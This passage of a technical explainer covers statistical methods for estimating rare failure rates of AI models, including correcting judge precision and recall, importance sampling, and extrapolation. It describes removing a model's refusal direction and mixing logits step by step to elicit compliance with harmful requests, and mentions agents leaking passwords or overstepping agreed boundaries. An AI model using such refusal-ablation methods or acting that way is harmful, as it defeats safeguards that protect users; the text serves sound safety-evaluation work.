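$$p = p_{\text{rep}} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}.$$

In the example, the precision is 8.3%, and $10.9 \times 0.083 / 0.9$ gives the true rate of one in 100,000. People would have to review about 1,100 flagged runs to estimate the precision to within 10%.

Wang and colleagues use the same formula to correct for the difference between the event their ruler detects and a real jailbreak. The precision must be measured on the distribution whose failure rate is being estimated, because it depends on how common failures are. On a test set in which half the responses are harmful, the judge in the example would have a precision of 99.99%, and using that figure would leave the estimate 12 times too high.

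Recall is harder to measure, because the failures the judge misses are hidden among a huge number of harmless runs. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that an AI judge had a recall of about 20% when evaluating agents that handle customers' transactions. On one dataset, the judge reported no defects, and the paper concludes that such a result can't bound the true rate without independent human labels. Even if the recall is known to be 20% and the judge never flags a harmless run, $n$ runs without a flag give an upper bound of $15/n$ instead of $3/n$.

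Mechanical checks can reduce reliance on a judge. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents stay within agreed boundaries under pressure to reach a goal. It reports a lower bound that counts only the violations a program can verify, and a second figure that adds the judge's findings. The judge flags too many violations, so the paper also gives a corrected figure, but only as a sensitivity analysis.

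### Why guided sampling finds the judge's mistakes

Importance sampling and splitting estimate the rate of whatever the judge flags. In the example, even the ideal proposal would produce 11 false alarms for every real failure, because that is the ratio among flagged runs under ordinary sampling.

Searching for a proposal can increase the share of false positives among flagged runs, because the search favours whichever flags are easiest to make more common. Suppose a judge looks for agents that leak passwords but also flags some runs that merely mention a password file. Making an agent mention the file is much easier than making it leak the contents, so a proposal trained on the judge's verdicts would probably learn to do that. The judge would flag more runs and the importance weights could be even, though hardly any runs contained a leak. The judge may also make more mistakes on the proposal's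 unusual text than on the ordinary text used to measure its false-positive rate.

To correct an importance-sampling estimate, reviewers should therefore check flagged runs from the proposal and count them by weight. If $J_i$ is 1 for a flagged run and $H_i$ is 1 for a run that a person confirms as a failure, the precision is

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i J_i H_i}{\sum_i w_i J_i}.$$

If flagged runs are drawn for review in proportion to their weights, the share confirmed as real estimates the weighted share of all flagged runs that are real. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* similarly describes sending the flagged items that most influence the estimate to experts when the measured rate jumps. Discarding false positives also reduces the effective sample size. If only 83 of 1,000 flagged runs are real and all have equal weights, the relative error is at least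 11%. Reviewing a batch partway through the search and fixing the judge before continuing would avoid wasting most of the final sample.

### Extrapolating from commoner failures

A different approach measures failures that are common enough to observe and extends the trend. Jones and colleagues do this across queries. They measure each test query's elicitation probability, the chance $p_i$ that it produces the unwanted behaviour, and convert it into a score,

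$$\psi_i = -\ln(-\ln p_i).$$

Extreme-value theory suggests that, for many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries with a score above $\psi$ is close to a straight line in $\psi$ when $\psi$ is large. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. If $Q(n)$ is the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, the line is

$$-\ln n = a\,Q(n) + b.$$

For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability $p$ of one in a million and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of one in 100,000. Each tenfold increase in queries then multiplies $-\ln p$ by 5/6, so the forecast probability for the riskiest query in 100,000 is 3.4 in 10,000.

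One test of this method used requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries from a sample of 100 to 1,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been much further off. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

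*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) explains this tendency to overestimate. It splits the forecast error into terms, assuming that test and deployment queries are independent draws from the same distribution and that scores vary smoothly with no ties. Fitting a line to a few top scores produces an error even if the true relationship is exactly straight, and any curvature adds a further error. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, which covers the same analysis, reports that the typical result is an overestimate.

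The third term has the opposite sign and applies when the test set lacks a rare, high-risk kind of query, which can make the forecast too low. If one query in 10,000 is of this kind, a test of 1,000 queries misses it 90% of the time, but 100,000 queries in deployment would include about ten. The paper proposes fine-tuning models to make their failures easier to forecast, and reports that this reduced the forecast error in a password game and a simple grid world.

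Extrapolation can also be used to predict how many prompts will succeed at least once in $k$ attempts. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, criticise the common practice of fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes. The points on the line come from the same samples, so their errors are correlated, and the trend at small $k$ may not hold at large $k$. They instead assume that the prompts' success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter curve between 0 and 1, and take most of their samples from the hardest prompts. With 10,000 samples in total, their predictions for up to 10,000 attempts per prompt were far more accurate than those of earlier methods. But the predictions depend mainly on the shape of the curve near zero, and a small sample contains few successes from prompts with such low success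 rates.

Logit Path Extrapolation, which Pernice and Aranguri published in May 2026, extrapolates between two models for a fixed prompt. This is the LessWrong method that mixes Qwen 3 4B with a second model. The second model is a copy of Qwen with its refusal direction removed, and the mixture's logits are

$$z_\alpha = \alpha\,z_{\text{original}} + (1-\alpha)\,z_{\text{altered}}.$$

The method has three steps:

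1. Start at $\alpha = 0.95$ and lower it in steps of 0.05, with 10 responses at each, until the mixture complies with the harmful request at least half the time.
2. Work back towards $\alpha = 1$ with up to 100 responses at each step, stopping when none complies.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and extend it to $\alpha = 1$, the original model.

For example, if the rate falls from 40% at $\alpha = 0.4$ to 1% at $\alpha = 0.7$, the line predicts 2.5 in 10,000 at $\alpha = 1$.

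Pernice and Aranguri's claim of 30 times fewer responses than direct sampling concerns sorting prompts. They took HarmBench requests that Qwen had refused 100 times in a row and tested how well each method separated the requests Qwen complied with at least once in 100,000 responses from those it never complied with. They measured this with the AUROC, which depends only on the ranking, so a method would get the same score if all its estimates were 100 times too high. The two groups also overlap in their true compliance rates, since a request with a rate of one in 100,000 has a 37% chance of producing no compliant response in 100,000 responses.

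Extrapolation also beat importance sampling in this test, but the test used the altered model as the proposal for the whole response, without the adjustments that Angell and colleagues make to keep a proposal close to the target. The test therefore doesn't show that extrapolation would beat their version of importance sampling.

Logit Path Extrapolation assumes that the logarithm of the compliance rate falls in a straight line all the way to $\alpha = 1$. Pernice and Aranguri observed this pattern but warn that it may not hold elsewhere. The log-probability of any single response is concave in $\alpha$, so it falls below the extended line and the estimate is too high. When a model can fail with several responses, the estimate can instead be far too low, as in the example of the two insults.

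Extrapolation and importance sampling depend on different assumptions, so each can be used to check the other. The check is weaker if both use the same altered model, because they may then miss the same failures. Ordinary runs can sometimes resolve a disagreement between them. If extrapolation gives 2.5 in 10,000 and importance sampling gives one in a million, 12,000 ordinary runs would contain three failures on average under the first estimate and almost certainly none under the second.
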